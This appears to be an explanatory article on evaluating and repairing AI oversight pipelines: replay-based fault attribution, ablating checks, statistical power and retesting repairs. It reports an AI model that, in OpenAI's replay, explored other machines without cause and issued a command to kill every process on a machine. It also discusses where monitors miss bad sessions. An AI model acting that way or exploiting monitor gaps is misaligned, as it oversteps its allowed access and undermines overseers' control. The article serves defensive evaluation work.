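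Research on AI agents shows how often a replay settles nothing. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, had a model read failed runs of Magentic-One and propose which step was at fault. They then changed the plan or an instruction at that step and reran the task three times from there. A suspicion counted as validated if at least two of the three runs succeeded, and as refuted if the agents carried out the change but made little progress. Over three datasets, the 234 suspicions came out like this:

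| Result | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Validated | 49 | 21% |
| Partly validated | 16 | 7% |
| Refuted | 46 | 20% |
| Inconclusive | 123 | 53% |

Many tests were inconclusive because the agents didn't carry out the change. In one, the change was an instruction to jump to the bottom of a web page, but the browsing agent had no tool for that and scrolled down only one screen. After the researchers added the tool and improved how the agent handled PDFs, three inconclusive cases became solvable. A replay of an oversight pipeline can be inconclusive for the same reason, for example if a new reviewer times out on the long sessions it was meant to catch.

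Some of the suspicions may have been validated by luck. If an unchanged rerun would succeed 20% of the time, about 10% of useless changes would still succeed in two runs out of three. *CausalFlow* (2026) uses a looser rule, counting a step as responsible if any of several replacements turns failure into success. With five replacements and a 10% chance that each rerun succeeds anyway, a harmless step would look responsible 41% of the time.

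Restoring an agent to the middle of a task can also introduce errors. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 such states from a benchmark in which tools fail at random, and continued each one with a fixed set of rules in place of a model. Five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, and restoring that position removed every difference. Pakhomov and Nijkamp conclude that researchers should compare an unedited replay with the live run, since comparing replays only with one another would have hidden the error.

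This matters for a monitor that can pause an agent, because the test depends on what the agent does next. A check that reads finished transcripts doesn't have this problem.

Replacing one check at a time is a but-for test, which can mislead when two checks, A and B, would both pass an item. Each looks fully responsible in an any-flag pipeline, where replacing either one stops the item, and neither does in an escalation chain, where both must be replaced. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes the same problem for steps in an agent's run and avoids it with the *Shapley value*, which averages the effect of changing each component over every order in which the components could be changed. In the chain, the item is stopped only when the second check is replaced. A and B are each second in one of the two orders, so each has a value of 1/2. The values are the same in the any-flag pipeline,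 where the first replacement stops the item.

Shah tested the method on an artificial model in which failure required two steps to go wrong together. It assigned those two steps values of 0.44 and 0.45, and assigned about zero to a third, irrelevant step. The number of combinations doubles with each added component, so a company should use the method only for two or three suspects.

### OpenAI's replay of earlier incidents

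In its July 2026 replay, OpenAI ran its long-running model again in settings where it had misbehaved before. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, but OpenAI tested them all together. In one miss that OpenAI judged low-severity, the model explored other machines without good reason. In another such miss, it issued a command to kill every process it could on one machine, which did no damage only because it timed out.

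Since the incidents, OpenAI had added a monitor that reviewed the whole course of a session and could pause it, made long sessions easier for users to inspect, and trained the model to remember its instructions better. OpenAI doesn't say whether the replay used the retrained model. It notes that the model wouldn't necessarily attempt the same misbehaviour each time, partly because OpenAI couldn't recreate the settings perfectly.

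Testing everything together was a reasonable way to decide whether to restore access, because staff would be using the whole system. But it is nearly useless for deciding which safeguard to keep or improve, because the monitor alone may have produced the result, or the new attempts may have been easier to catch.

To separate these explanations, OpenAI could replay each setting with every pairing of the old or retrained model and the old or new monitor. Running each pairing ten times would allow for variation in the model's behaviour. The old model with the old monitor is the control, and comparing it with the old model and new monitor would show the effect of the new monitor alone. OpenAI could also give both monitors the same recorded sessions, which would keep the misbehaviour identical but wouldn't test the pause.

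### Removing or altering a check

Removing a check in a test environment shows what it contributes, but the result depends on how the checks are arranged. In an any-flag pipeline, removing a check can only add misses. In the earlier chain, where A, B and C pass 40%, 20% and 5% of bad items, removing A would cut the misses from 544 to 240, because every item would reach B. But A's purpose is to spare B from reading everything, so the test has to count the extra reading as well as the misses before the company decides whether to remove A.

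If the company already has every check's verdict on every item, it can calculate most of what removing a check would show. Actually removing the check is more useful when other components react to its absence. For example, human reviewers may read less carefully when they know that a classifier has screened the cases first, or more hastily when removing the classifier makes their queue longer.

The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) lists neutralizing an event in an agent's run as an alternative to deleting or replacing it. Engineers could neutralize a check by leaving it running but ignoring its verdict, which keeps the delays the same.

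Altering a check can show which part of it is at fault, much as mutation-based fault localization does for a program. Suppose engineers change one part of a model reviewer at a time and run each version on the same 200 known-bad items:

| Change to the reviewer | Bad items passed |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Reworded instructions | 57 |
| Stronger model | 52 |
| Full transcript instead of a summary | 22 |

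The summary is the main problem, and a company that had bought the stronger model would have fixed little.

Methods that alter programs are slow because there is so much to alter. In Küçük and colleagues' comparison, a method that reverses conditions in failing runs took an average of 11 minutes, while the ordinary formulas took about 4 seconds. They found that UniVal, which changes nothing, was more accurate and took under a minute. A check has perhaps a dozen parts worth changing, so time is much less of an obstacle.

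Some evidence suggests that the extra work helps. *Causal Program Dependence Analysis* (2021) uses deliberate changes to find which parts of a program affect which others. On the Siemens programs, it put 166% more faulty elements at the top of its list of suspects than spectrum-based formulas did. But those programs contain planted faults, and mutation methods have done much better on planted faults than on real ones.

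### How many items a test needs

When two checks examine the same items, *McNemar's test* shows whether one is better. It uses only the items on which they disagree. Suppose an old and a new reviewer each examine 200 known-bad items:

| | New reviewer flagged | New reviewer passed |
|---|---|---|
| Old reviewer flagged | 154 | 6 |
| Old reviewer passed | 18 | 22 |

The old reviewer passed 40 items (20%) and the new one passed 28 (14%). The 176 items on which they agree don't favour either. If the reviewers were equally good, each of the 24 disagreements would be like a coin toss. The usual formula is

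(18 − 6)² ÷ (18 + 6) = 6.0

A result above 3.84 would happen by chance less than 5% of the time. With so few disagreements, the exact coin-toss calculation is safer, and it gives a 2.3% probability of a split at least this uneven. If the reviewers had instead passed 40 items from one set of 200 and 28 from a different set of 200, the probability would be about 11%, which is too high to rule out luck.

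Before running a test, engineers should work out how many items they need. *Power* is the chance that a test will detect a difference that really exists, and 80% is a common target. If *p* and *q* are the two pass rates, and each check gets its own set of items, the number needed in each set is about

7.85 × (*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)) ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

The 7.85 comes from requiring 80% power and a 5% risk of a false positive.

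| Pass rates to tell apart | Items per check |
|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | 80 |
| 20% and 10% | 200 |
| 15% and 10% | 680 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 |

Testing both checks on the same items saves a lot of work. About 200 shared items are enough to tell a 20% miss rate from a 10% one if the checks' errors are unrelated. About 120 are enough if the worse check also misses 70% of the items that the better check misses.

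These figures assume the items are independent. Twenty rewordings of each of ten incidents don't count as 200 independent items, because a check that catches one version will probably catch most of the others. Running a reviewer five times on one item doesn't give five independent items either.

A company that finds 20 misses a year would need ten years to collect 200. An audit that finds one bad item in every 5,000 would have to cover a million items to find that many. Items that the pipeline stopped are easier to collect, but some check was able to recognise every one of them. When bad items are this rare, seeding is the only practical way to get enough of them.

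Even seeding may not be enough to test a strong pipeline as a whole. If a repair cuts the misses in an any-flag pipeline from 4 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, detecting the change would take about 11,700 items for each version. Running the same items through both versions would reduce this to about 4,000, if the repair causes no new misses. Testing the repaired check by itself is easier, because halving a 20% pass rate is detectable with 200 items.

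### Choosing a repair and testing it again

The repair that prevents the most misses may not be the best value, and the cheapest one to make can be expensive to live with. Suppose a reviewer is the last check in its pipeline. It reads a million sessions a month, including 500 bad ones, and passes 100 of those. People spend ten minutes on each false alarm, at $60 an hour. The company is considering two repairs:

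| | Lower the threshold | Read full transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Misses prevented per month | 30 | 60 |
| False alarms added per month | 3,000 | 200 |
| Computing cost | $0 | $20,000 |
| Cost of reading false alarms | $30,000 | $2,000 |
| Cost per miss prevented | $1,000 | $367 |

Lowering the threshold creates extra work that is easy to overlook because it falls on the people who read the flags. If the company doesn't hire more reviewers, they will have to read faster and may start closing real cases by mistake.

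Measuring the added false alarms takes little labelling. In the example, the lower threshold raises the false-alarm rate from about 0.1% to 0.4%. Detecting that increase takes around 4,300 ordinary sessions for each setting, and people need to read only the 20 or so that the reviewer flags.

The company should then retest the repaired check and the whole pipeline on items that played no part in finding the fault or choosing the repair. Suppose engineers try ten new prompts, each on a different set of 100 bad items, and every prompt has a true pass rate of 20%. By chance, the best of the ten will pass only about 14 items. An engineer who reports that figure will be claiming an improvement that doesn't exist, and the same prompt would probably pass about 20% of a fresh set. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its tests of monitors, which keep only the cases where an intervention appears to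 have changed a model's behaviour. In many of those cases, the apparent change may be sampling noise rather than an effect of the intervention.

The safest way to have fresh items is to set some aside at the start, say 300 out of 900, and keep them unseen until the repair is ready. They should come from different scenarios, because a reworded version of a known incident mainly tests whether the check has learned that incident. If the repaired pipeline stops all 300, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on its miss rate for such items. A test this size can't confirm an improvement from 0.4% to 0.2%, but it would reveal a repair that broke something else, for example by lengthening the transcript so much that the next check times out.

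Later adjustments need a retest too. OpenAI made its first safeguards conservative and has since tuned them to interrupt users less. It says the tuning hasn't weakened them, but the July replay ran before the tuning was finished. Showing that the current version catches as much would require another replay.
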